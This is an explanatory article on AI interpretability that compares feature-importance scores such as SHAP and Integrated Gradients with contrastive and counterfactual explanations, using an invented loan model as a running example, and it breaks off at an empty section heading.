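# Contrastive and counterfactual explanation compared with feature importance in AI interpretability

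## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the study of why AI systems give the outputs they do. The system under study is a model, a computer program that turns an input into an output, usually by a rule it learned from data rather than one a programmer wrote. The parts of the input are called features. These may be an applicant's income and debts in a bank's model, the pixels in an image classifier, or the words of a prompt in a language model. According to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), people in the field generally count any information about what influences the model's decision as an explanation, which is broad enough to include several quite different things.

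Suppose that a person applies for a loan, a model refuses it, and the person asks why. An invented model, the strict lender, keeps the arithmetic easy. It approves an application only if the income is at least 40,000 and the debts are at most 10,000. The applicant, also invented, has an income of 30,000 and debts of 15,000. Here is the strict lender's output for those figures and for three altered versions of them:

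| Income | Debts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 15,000 | refused |
| 40,000 | 15,000 | refused |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | refused |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | approved |

The bank could give the applicant any of these answers, and each would be correct on its own terms:

- Income accounts for half of the refusal and debts for the other half.
- The lender refused rather than approved because the income was below 40,000 and the debts were above 10,000.
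- With an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000, the lender would have approved.

"Half and half" is a pair of feature importance scores, also called attributions. Each score measures how much one feature contributed to the output, relative to a reference input called a baseline. Here the baseline is an applicant who only just qualifies, with 40,000 and 10,000. The halves are Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The answer with "rather than" is a contrastive explanation, and the answer with new figures is a counterfactual explanation, a changed input for which the model would have given another output.

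The contrastive and counterfactual answers are nearly the same for the strict lender, because its rule fits on one line and it has only two outputs, but they differ for most models.

### Comparing outcomes and comparing inputs

A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the "fact" and the alternative that the questioner has in mind the "foil". For the applicant, the fact is the refusal and the foil is presumably approval. A counterfactual explanation compares two inputs, the real one and an altered one.

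Images show the difference better than loans do, since an image classifier may have hundreds of possible outputs. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes a classifier that correctly labels a picture as a crow. A list of the features that mattered would include beak, feathers, wings and feet. Someone who asks "why a crow instead of a magpie?" gets little from that list, because a magpie has all of these too. The useful answer is the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. This answer includes only what separates the fact (crow) from the foil (magpie), and it doesn't require a second picture.

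When a model labels a picture "crow", a person may want to know why it didn't label it "magpie". One way to produce a counterfactual explanation is to alter the picture bit by bit until the label changes. If the new label is "emu", the altered picture is a good counterfactual explanation of "crow", but it doesn't help the person who was wondering about magpies.

An explanation can be both, if the search for an altered input accepts only inputs that lead to the foil. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives the usual formula. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the real input, *y\** for the foil and *d* for some measure of distance. The explanation is then the solution of

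$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y^*,$$

that is, the nearest input that the model labels *y\**. Comparing it with *x* gives an answer to why the model said what it said rather than *y\**. (How to measure "nearest" is a problem of its own.)

A foil can also be something that actually happened in another case. The applicant may ask why the lender refused their application but approved their sister's. Miller treats this as a separate type of contrastive question because answering it requires comparing two real applications.

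Usage in the literature is looser than these definitions. Mattioli and colleagues class counterfactual explanations as a kind of contrastive explanation, which is reasonable where the foil is clear. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) uses "contrastive explanation" for any plausible altered input that changes the decision. The term has a narrower meaning in formal explainable AI, where researchers use logic to prove statements about a model. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a contrastive explanation as a set of features that can be changed to alter the output while all other features keep their values, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. For the strict lender, the set is income and debts together, because no income wins approval while the debts stand at 15,000. The set identifies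 the features whose change could alter the decision but gives no target figures. Ignatiev and colleagues reserve "counterfactual" for explanations that also specify new values and guarantee a different output.

### Three uses of the word "counterfactual"

In work on explaining decisions to the people they affect, a counterfactual is a nearby input that gets a different output from the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who was rejected with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. In their definition, some variables change, ideally as little as possible, while the others stay constant, and the model returns a different score. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that the different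 output is usually one that somebody wants.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "counterfactual" to mean what would have happened in the same case had something been different. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarizes the three steps of his method: infer the hidden state from what happened, replace the action, and predict again through the same mechanism.

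*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, in a world where people save 30% of their salary. The balance is 0.3 times the salary plus a remainder *U* that varies from person to person. For this applicant, *U* = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If the salary had been $85,000 and *U* had stayed the same, the balance would have been 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Keeping *U* fixed makes the answer specific to this applicant. Leaving it out would give $25,500, the balance of a person with no remainder.

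Nobody can observe that $28,000, because the applicant did not earn the higher salary. Pearl puts such counterfactual questions on the top rung of his ladder of causation, above questions about correlation and about the effects of an experiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes them as questions about the same instance under an intervention that nobody observed.

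Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare causal inference, Pearl's field, with explainable AI in *From What Ifs to Insights*. Both fields use if-then statements whose "if" part is false. A researcher in causal inference picks the "if" (the patient did not take the drug) and wants to know the "then", whereas someone explaining a model picks the "then" (the bank approves the loan) and looks for an "if" that would bring it about. So "counterfactual" tends to refer to an outcome in causal inference and to an input in explainable AI, which explains much of the confusion between the two fields.

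Researchers who study the insides of language models use "counterfactual" in yet another sense, for one prompt in a pair. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, pairs "The manager", which should be followed by "is", with "The managers", which should be followed by "are". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The prompt that supplies the copied values is the counterfactual input.

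A counterfactual prompt need not lead to a different answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes some counterfactual inputs with the same correct answer as the original. A prompt counts as counterfactual because of its role in the experiment. Mueller also applies the word to any internal value that a part of the model would not have taken on the original prompt without intervention.

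### What-ifs about the model and what-ifs about the world

A what-if question is about what the model would output if a stated feature were different. Usually one can answer it by changing the feature and running the model again. This assumes, as Shmueli and colleagues state, that the model is given and deterministic, so anyone with access to it can run it on any input and will get the same output each time they repeat that input. Each of the four rows in the strict lender's table is one such run. The applicant rarely has that access and depends on the bank for it.

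A counterfactual explanation of a model's output can be true even if the model is inaccurate. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's score to a person's belief. Somebody may trust another person because that person is a Capricorn. "If you thought this person was a Leo, you would not trust them" could then be a true statement about the believer, though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a model's score requires no knowledge of causal relationships outside the model.

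Suppose someone asks a language model its favourite colour, gets "Blue", and wonders what it would have answered if asked its favourite food. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that everyone agrees on the procedure if the model is set to behave deterministically: ask the other question and read the answer. Researchers disagree about what to do when the model chooses each word partly at random, as it normally does. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers random draws that could have produced the original sentence and reuses them in the altered run, much as the savings example kept *U*. Beckers would just run the model again. On that view, nothing further determines which word is chosen at random, so there are no underlying draws to keep, and reusing inferred ones pulls the new output towards the old one. That pull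 is useful for some purposes, but a counterfactual explanation consists of a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference to the output, and the pull makes such changes harder to find. Rerunning the model therefore seems the better default, at least for explanation.

A counterfactual can be true of a model without describing a change in the world. Freiesleben imagines a bank whose online loan form asks for the number of pets, among other things. The model approves an applicant's loan if she enters two more pets than she has, although her finances are unchanged.

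Karimi and colleagues distinguish two questions about a refused loan applicant: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile? The model is enough to answer the first question, but the second also requires information the model does not contain about how the features affect one another in the real world. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about credit scoring, where a counterfactual explanation gives applicants a profile to reach but not the actions that would lead to it.

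Advice taken directly from altered inputs can be wrong as well as incomplete, because changing one input can change others. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, the nearest altered inputs for an applicant earning $75,000 are a salary of $100,000 with the same bank balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary. But a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 in savings, and the two changes together count in the applicant's favour, so the altered inputs set the target far too high. Such advice can also fail entirely. In the paper's crop-yield example, the explanation recommends a higher elevation, but moving uphill also alters other conditions, and the prediction may stay the same.

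The same goes for the strict lender. The bank can enter 40,000 and 10,000 today and see that the model approves. But running the model won't show whether the applicant could earn another 10,000 without, say, borrowing for a car to reach the new job.

Explaining a model's prediction is also different from explaining the thing it predicts. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* stresses that the prediction is always an effect of the input, whereas the thing predicted may be a cause of it. For example, if a model diagnoses flu from a patient's temperature, lowering the temperature changes the diagnosis but does not cure the flu. "If your temperature had been normal, the model would not have diagnosed flu" is therefore a sound explanation of the diagnosis but no help in treating the flu. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) warns that readers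 easily take such statements as claims about the world. This often happens with loans, probably because an applicant who is told "with a higher income you would have been approved" naturally takes it as advice.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers hold five main positions on how to explain a model. Some defend importance scores, some want contrastive explanations, and some want counterfactual ones. A fourth group keeps the scores but measures them against an alternative that the questioner chooses. Many who work on language models prefer to intervene on the internals and see what changes. The disputes are about four questions: what people actually ask about a model, whether importance scores can answer what-if questions, whether a counterfactual gives a definite answer, and whether any of these explanations help the people who receive them.

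## The case for feature importance

Defenders of importance scores can point to linear models, for which nobody disputes the scores. If a lender's model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, anyone can read each feature's share of the result off the formula. Most models in use are not linear, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. The strict lender, for instance, ignores income once the debts are too high. The main importance methods are different ways of producing the same kind of list of shares for a nonlinear model.

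### Four ways to score a feature

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with exactly this comparison. They studied neural networks that classify images. For small enough changes to an image, such a network behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient, meaning the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes. If *S* is the network's score for a label and *w* is the gradient at the image being explained, then for any image *I* close to that one

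$$S(I) \approx w^\top I + b,$$

where *b* is a constant. A pixel's importance is the size of its entry in *w*, and a picture of these sizes is a saliency map. It takes only one backward pass through the network to compute. The maps did tend to light up the object itself. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition and got an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from labels and never from positions.

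The gradient can be misleading where the model is flat. At an income of 30,000 and debts of 15,000, a small change in either figure does not change the strict lender's decision, so the gradient is zero for both features, even though both count against the applicant.

LIME looks further afield. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that one can run. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a picture, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original:

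$$\arg\min_{g} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f*, *π* weights the copies by their closeness to the input *x*, and *Ω* penalizes complexity, which in practice limits *g* to a handful of features. The weights in *g* are the importance scores. Because LIME is still a local method, the copies may all fall in the flat region. If every altered applicant has an income between 25,000 and 35,000, the strict lender refuses them all and LIME's scores are zero too.

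Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flatness by bringing in a baseline. Their argument was that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare it with a case in which the cause is absent. For an image classifier, the baseline might be a completely black picture. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x* and adds up the gradient along the way:

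$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Suppose a model has one feature, and its output equals that feature up to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0. But on the path from a baseline of 0 to that input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in output. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are usually enough to approximate the average. The method needs an output that changes continuously, so it can't handle the strict lender, whose output jumps.

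Shapley values can. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group has earned among its members. For a model, the members are the features. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. With *N* for the set of all features, the score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

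The bracketed term is what feature *i* adds when the features in *S* are already included. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orderings in which exactly those features come before *i*.

For the strict lender, code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and take as the baseline an approved applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 5,000. Now switch this person's figures to those of the refused applicant (30,000 and 15,000) one at a time. Whichever figure changes first turns the approval into a refusal, and the other then has nothing left to change:

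| Order of switching | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Debts, then income | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Another calculation gives the same numbers. The low income alone would lower the model's output by 1, and so would the high debts alone. Together they also lower it by only 1, rather than 2, so their joint effect is +1. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, Shapley values divide a joint effect equally among the features involved, which here gives −1 + 1/2 = −1/2 for each.

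SHAP, the best-known method built on Shapley values, usually takes a set of background cases as its baseline and averages over them. Either of this applicant's two figures is enough on its own for the lender to refuse, so the averaging changes only the starting point. If 60% of the background applicants qualify, each feature gets −0.3.

### Why a unique division appealed

The two scores of −1/2 add up to −1, which is the applicant's output (0) minus the baseline's (1). This property is completeness:

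$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

With a set of background cases, the last term is the model's average output on those cases. Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as a check that the account leaves nothing out. They think it matters most when people use the model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

Linearity is the other property defenders most often cite. If a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its importance scores should be the same weighted sum of theirs. A bank that averages the outputs of two models can then average their importance scores too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for models whose features don't interact, in which each feature should get the score it would get if considered alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete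 and linear.

By 2017 researchers had many methods for scoring features but no good way to choose among them. One could delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the network's output falls, but it may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything the network has seen. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that separated a bad method from a bad model or from artefacts of the altered data, so they started from properties that any good method should have.

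Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a sum of one number per feature. They then required these numbers to have three properties. The numbers must add up to the output, once a base value is included for the case where no feature is known. A missing feature must get zero. The third property, consistency, requires that a feature's number not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's formula can also produce them, but only with one particular weighting of the altered copies of the input, and LIME's designers had chosen their weighting by rule of thumb.

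Someone who accepts the three properties no longer has to argue about which method is best. Consistency also rules out some real mistakes. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) examines an older way of scoring features in decision trees, which are models that make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. The older method in effect used only one order of the features, the order of the questions. When a tree required several conditions to hold at once, the first question therefore got much less credit than the last, though all the conditions were equally necessary. Shapley values give them equal credit. The strict lender's approval rule also requires all its conditions to hold, so its designer would presumably expect the equal halves.

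However, uniqueness depends on the properties one starts from. Suppose that a model outputs the smaller of two features, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole increase to the first feature, because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from baseline to input, whereas Shapley values credit half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restored uniqueness using different sets of axioms.

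### What the scores are for

A counterfactual explanation of a refusal mentions the features that change and passes over the rest. Shapley values give every feature a number, including those that counted in the applicant's favour. They also don't require anyone to guess what the questioner has in mind. To answer "why a crow?" contrastively, one has to know whether the person is thinking of magpies or emus, and a developer who checks ten thousand predictions overnight has no questioner to consult. Someone does have to choose a baseline, but can choose it once for all ten thousand. (Some researchers do pick the baseline to match a particular foil.)

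Scores for single cases can also be combined to describe the whole model, since they are all in the units of the output. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees. They applied it to a model that predicts deaths over twenty years from 79 features of 14,407 people. Plotting everyone's scores together showed risk factors that are rare but have very large effects for the few people who have them. A ranking by average importance could easily rank these factors low. The same technique also identified the features that were making a hospital model's predictions of procedure length worse over time.

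Developers mostly want to find errors, and the defenders' best evidence is about this use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its accuracy was 94% on held-back posts but only 57.3% on new web pages about the two subjects. LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and is unrelated to religion. A version trained without many of these accidental clues did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong model. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning generally chose the right one after seeing explanations from both.

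In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without and then with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may be due to the second look. But a second look alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 25, particularly since the explanation showed the students the snow.

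Sundararajan and colleagues found an accidental error in a network that predicts how molecules behave. Several atoms of the same molecule had identical importance scores despite having different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

The same reasoning applies to discrimination. A large score for age in a loan refusal is a reason to suspect that the lender relies on age, and auditors use SHAP to look for such reliance. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) scores the separate levels of a sensitive attribute as well as the attribute as a whole.

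The methods from the papers of 2013 to 2017 are still in everyday use. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches saliency maps, with the warning that they tend to be noisy. It also covers Grad-CAM, which applies the gradient to a late layer of the network and produces a coarser but more meaningful map. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), much of the research on importance scores now builds on Shapley values. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe the use of SHAP as ubiquitous, although they consider its scores flawed and potentially misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues list clinical trials, alerts in intensive care and cancer diagnosis among the applications of feature importance, but they prove that complete and linear methods can do no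 better than guessing on some what-if questions.

### What the scores depend on

Lundberg and Lee's theorem yields a unique answer only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be missing. Their 2017 paper averaged the model's output over cases that share the known feature values. The alternative, the marginal version, fills in the missing features from background cases, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that SHAP's creators came to favour the marginal version for its causal interpretation, and that the most common software uses it. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but features in real data rarely are. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not postcodes. The marginal version gives the postcode a score of zero, while the original may not, because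 postcodes help predict income.

The scores also depend on the background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different background samples can give different explanations of the same output. For the strict lender, a sample in which 40% of applicants qualify would change the scores of −0.3 to −0.2. Switching to another method can also change which features rank highest. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts hospital admission. LIME's top features were the patient's complaints, whereas SHAP's were demographic.

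A less obvious choice is how to represent the features. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts income from US census data. Without changing the model, they sorted people's ages into 12 groups of equal width, with one typical age standing for each group, before computing the explanation. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.37. When they retrained the model on grouped ages, the rank of age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. They then used an algorithm to search for the groupings that would make age look least important. These groupings usually hid age better than groups of equal width did, and at least 88% of the resulting explanations still added up to the model's original decision. A company could use the same method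 to hide its reliance on age.

This can happen with the strict lender. Suppose the bank puts all incomes below 60,000 into one group and enters 45,000 for everyone in it. The refused applicant and the baseline applicant now have the same income, so income contributes nothing and debts get the full −1. The application is still refused and the scores still add up, but the low income is no longer part of the explanation.

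One can reply that SHAP's explanation was correct here. It explained the refusal of somebody with an income of 45,000, and such a person's income isn't the problem. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) proved a general version of this point for KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model. Explaining a model on grouped ages is equivalent to explaining the original model on a person whose age has been rounded, against background cases with rounded ages. So the scores change because the input has changed. Patel also measured the size of the change for 120 people, using a model trained on older census data. The typical change in age's score was between 2.4 and 59 times as large as the change from rerunning SHAP with new random samples. But the order of the features hardly changed, and in the typical case the top three stayed the same under every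 grouping.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Patel reports medians and used ordinary groupings, whereas Hwang and colleagues also looked for the worst cases and found them. Patel also says that people who want to know whether age mattered a lot or a little need the sizes of the importance scores, not just their order. SHAP is probably still good enough for making a shortlist of features to check, but it isn't good enough for telling an applicant how much their age counted.

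A broader reply is to accept that scores always depend on such choices and to insist that people state them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method is free of assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation, explaining to the reader, say a doctor, what a SHAP value does and doesn't mean. Both proposals are sensible and should help when the person computing the scores is honest. They do little against a company that regroups ages on purpose, because the auditor may only receive the regrouped data. Hwang and colleagues have no technical defence either, and recommend that audits cover both the model and how the company prepared its data.

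## The case for contrastive explanation

The importance scores for the refused applicant explain why the lender refused. Supporters of contrastive explanation think that nobody can explain this well without knowing the foil, the alternative the applicant has in mind. They took the idea from philosophers and psychologists who studied how people explain ordinary events to one another, most of whom wrote long before anyone needed to explain neural networks.

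### One question with two right answers

According to a famous story, a reporter asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "Because that's where the money is." Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, treat this as a mismatch of foils. The reporter wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, and as an answer to that question it is hard to improve on. It just doesn't help the reporter, since honest people also know where the money is. (Sutton later denied having said it, and wrote that he robbed banks because he enjoyed it, which does answer the reporter.)

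The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, made the same point about the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first. Van Fraassen, who credits the point to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson, concluded that a why-question really has the form "Why *P*, in contrast to the other members of *X*?" Here *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that people seldom state because the context makes it clear.

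The contrast class can determine whether the question has an answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only a few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if someone who knows that everyone in his country club has had untreated syphilis asks why he has paresis when the other members don't, there is no answer, because syphilis doesn't distinguish him from them.

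Context also determines what sort of factor the questioner is asking about. In an example van Fraassen borrows from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, a physician blames a road death on a haemorrhage, a barrister on a negligent driver, a carriage-builder on a faulty brake and a town planner on tall shrubs at the corner. One can't simply add these answers together, because the planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what would have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and asks what would have happened with better brakes.

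Van Fraassen held that an explanation is an answer to a question, not a body of information. An all-knowing being would have the information needed to answer any why-question, but that information would not be an explanation. On this view, even a complete and correct list of importance scores is only information that somebody could use to answer a question.

The psychologist Denis Hilton reached a similar position in 1990. He treated explanation as a form of conversation, so an explanation should be relevant and leave out what the listener already knows or doesn't need. Hilton separated working out the causes of an event from choosing which of them to mention. The choice depends on what puzzles the listener, who is usually puzzled because they expected a different event, the foil. In philosophy, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also treats the relevant alternatives as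 depending on context, including the interests of whoever is asking.

### A cause that makes a difference

Van Fraassen required an answer to favour the fact over the rest of the contrast class, but favouring is hard to define. Hannson had proposed a test on which an answer is good if it makes the fact more probable than the average member of the class. Van Fraassen pointed out that useless answers pass this test. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this test "she took vitamin C" would explain why a patient recovered rather than stayed ill, even if the vitamin does nothing, and "the barometer fell" would explain a storm.

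Peter Lipton replaced probabilities with causes in a 1990 paper. Under his difference condition, a good answer to "why *P* rather than *Q*?" names a cause of *P* that has no corresponding event in the history of not-*Q*. This rules out vitamin C, which didn't cause the recovery, and the barometer, which doesn't cause storms.

Miller illustrates the condition with an example in which Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because it was just as much a reason to do that.

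The word "corresponding" is there because of an earlier proposal by the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it enough to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been part of the history of the foil. In Lipton's counterexample, Melbourne and Oxford both invite Lewis to lecture, and he goes to Melbourne. The Melbourne invitation helped to cause the trip and would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. Yet it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, since Oxford had invited him too. If only Melbourne had invited him, the invitation would explain it.

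Lipton compared this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator takes two mostly similar cases and looks for how they differ. A contrastive question therefore makes sense only if the fact and the foil have largely similar histories. For example, it makes sense to ask why a model labeled a picture a crow rather than a magpie, but not why it labeled the picture a crow rather than refusing a loan.

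A foil is useful in practice mainly because it narrows down which causes to mention. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), observed that every event has a causal history that is enormous, if not infinite. The causes of one car crash include the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car, but people mention only a few. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, notes that a spark and the oxygen in the air both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. If the foil is the same room without a fire, the difference condition rules out the oxygen, because it would have been there anyway.

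Psychologists disagree about how people make this selection. Cheng and Novick (1991) argue that people look for a factor that varies with the effect across the cases they are considering. On this account, accident investigators don't blame gravity for a plane crash, although no plane would crash without it, because gravity is the same for every flight. Cheng and Novick ran two experiments to compare their account with rival ones, in which people choose whatever is abnormal or whatever is most informative in conversation. The disagreement matters less here because their account also makes the answer depend on comparison cases.

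An explainer who knows the foil also needs to know less. Miller illustrates this with a program that classifies arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, the explainer can answer that the animal in the image has six legs, provided the program does count legs. That is enough to rule out a spider, though a full explanation of the beetle label would also need to mention the wings and eyes. The foil also helps the explainer see which part of the model's behaviour the person doesn't understand.

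### How the argument reached AI

Miller's 2019 survey brought this literature to the attention of AI researchers, who had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main conclusions. People want contrastive explanations. They select one or two causes from many, and their selection is biased. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is a social activity, in which the explainer takes account of what the other person believes.

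Miller argues that extracting and displaying the causes of a decision is causal attribution, which is not necessarily explanation, and that much work in explainable AI had stopped there. Explaining the fact and the foil separately is also not enough. A reader given one list of features that count towards "crow" and another of features that count towards "magpie" still has to work out the difference they asked about.

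Miller could draw on a large experimental literature for the claim that people select a few causes. Other research suggested that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, as one would predict if they had a foil in mind. There is also direct evidence that foils affect explanations. In a 2017 study cited by Besch and Gerstenberg, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked people to explain why an item belonged to a certain category and found that the explanations implicitly referred to an alternative category.

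Miller calls the claim that *all* why-questions are contrastive "not merely philosophical" and points to experiments, but experiments of this kind can only show that foils often matter. The universal claim rests on the agreement of most authors in the field, and Miller reports that some disagree. Lipton's claim that contrastive questions are easier to answer also rests on argument, though a convincing one, rather than on empirical findings. Miller's survey is about everyday explanation, mostly between people, so his suggestion that laypeople will find contrastive explanations of AI more intuitive was a prediction. It was a reasonable one in 2018, and user studies have since examined it.

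### Defining a contrastive cause

The notion of a "corresponding event" is hard to use in a program. Miller's other 2018 paper, *Contrastive Explanation*, restates the difference condition using structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from others. The strict lender is a very small model of this kind, in which income and debts determine the decision.

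Miller builds on a definition of "actual cause" by Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Roughly, a set of values is an actual cause of an outcome if changing those values would have prevented it, perhaps with certain other variables held at their real values, and if no smaller set meets this condition. The refused applicant's income is not an actual cause by itself, because the lender would still have refused the applicant with an income of 40,000 and the same debts. The low income and the high debts together are an actual cause, and each is a partial cause.

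Miller then defines a contrastive cause for each of two kinds of question. The first kind, "Why *P* rather than *Q*?", compares the actual outcome of one case with another outcome it might have had. Its contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables. One setting contains the variables' actual values and is at least a partial cause of the fact. The other contains values that would be at least a partial cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two settings must differ in every variable and should include as many such differences as possible. An explanation of why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie would pair dark plumage with partly white plumage and leave out the beak, which is the same in both.

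The other kind of question compares two real cases, such as the applicant's and their sister's. The contrastive cause is again a pair, but one half is a partial cause of the applicant's refusal and the other is a partial cause of the sister's approval. Both halves describe things that happened, so the explainer doesn't need to construct a hypothetical situation. The explanation leaves out differences that had no effect on either decision, such as the two applicants' addresses if the lender ignores addresses.

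The two kinds of question are easy to confuse because both can contain the words "rather than". One test is whether fact and foil could both have been true. A classifier that gives one label per picture can't label the same picture both a crow and a magpie, but the lender could have approved both sisters. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber had already drawn this distinction in 2002, and they added a third comparison, of one object at two times. For example, an applicant might ask why a bank's model refused an application in June that it had approved in March. The answer may be that the model changed.

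### A version in logic

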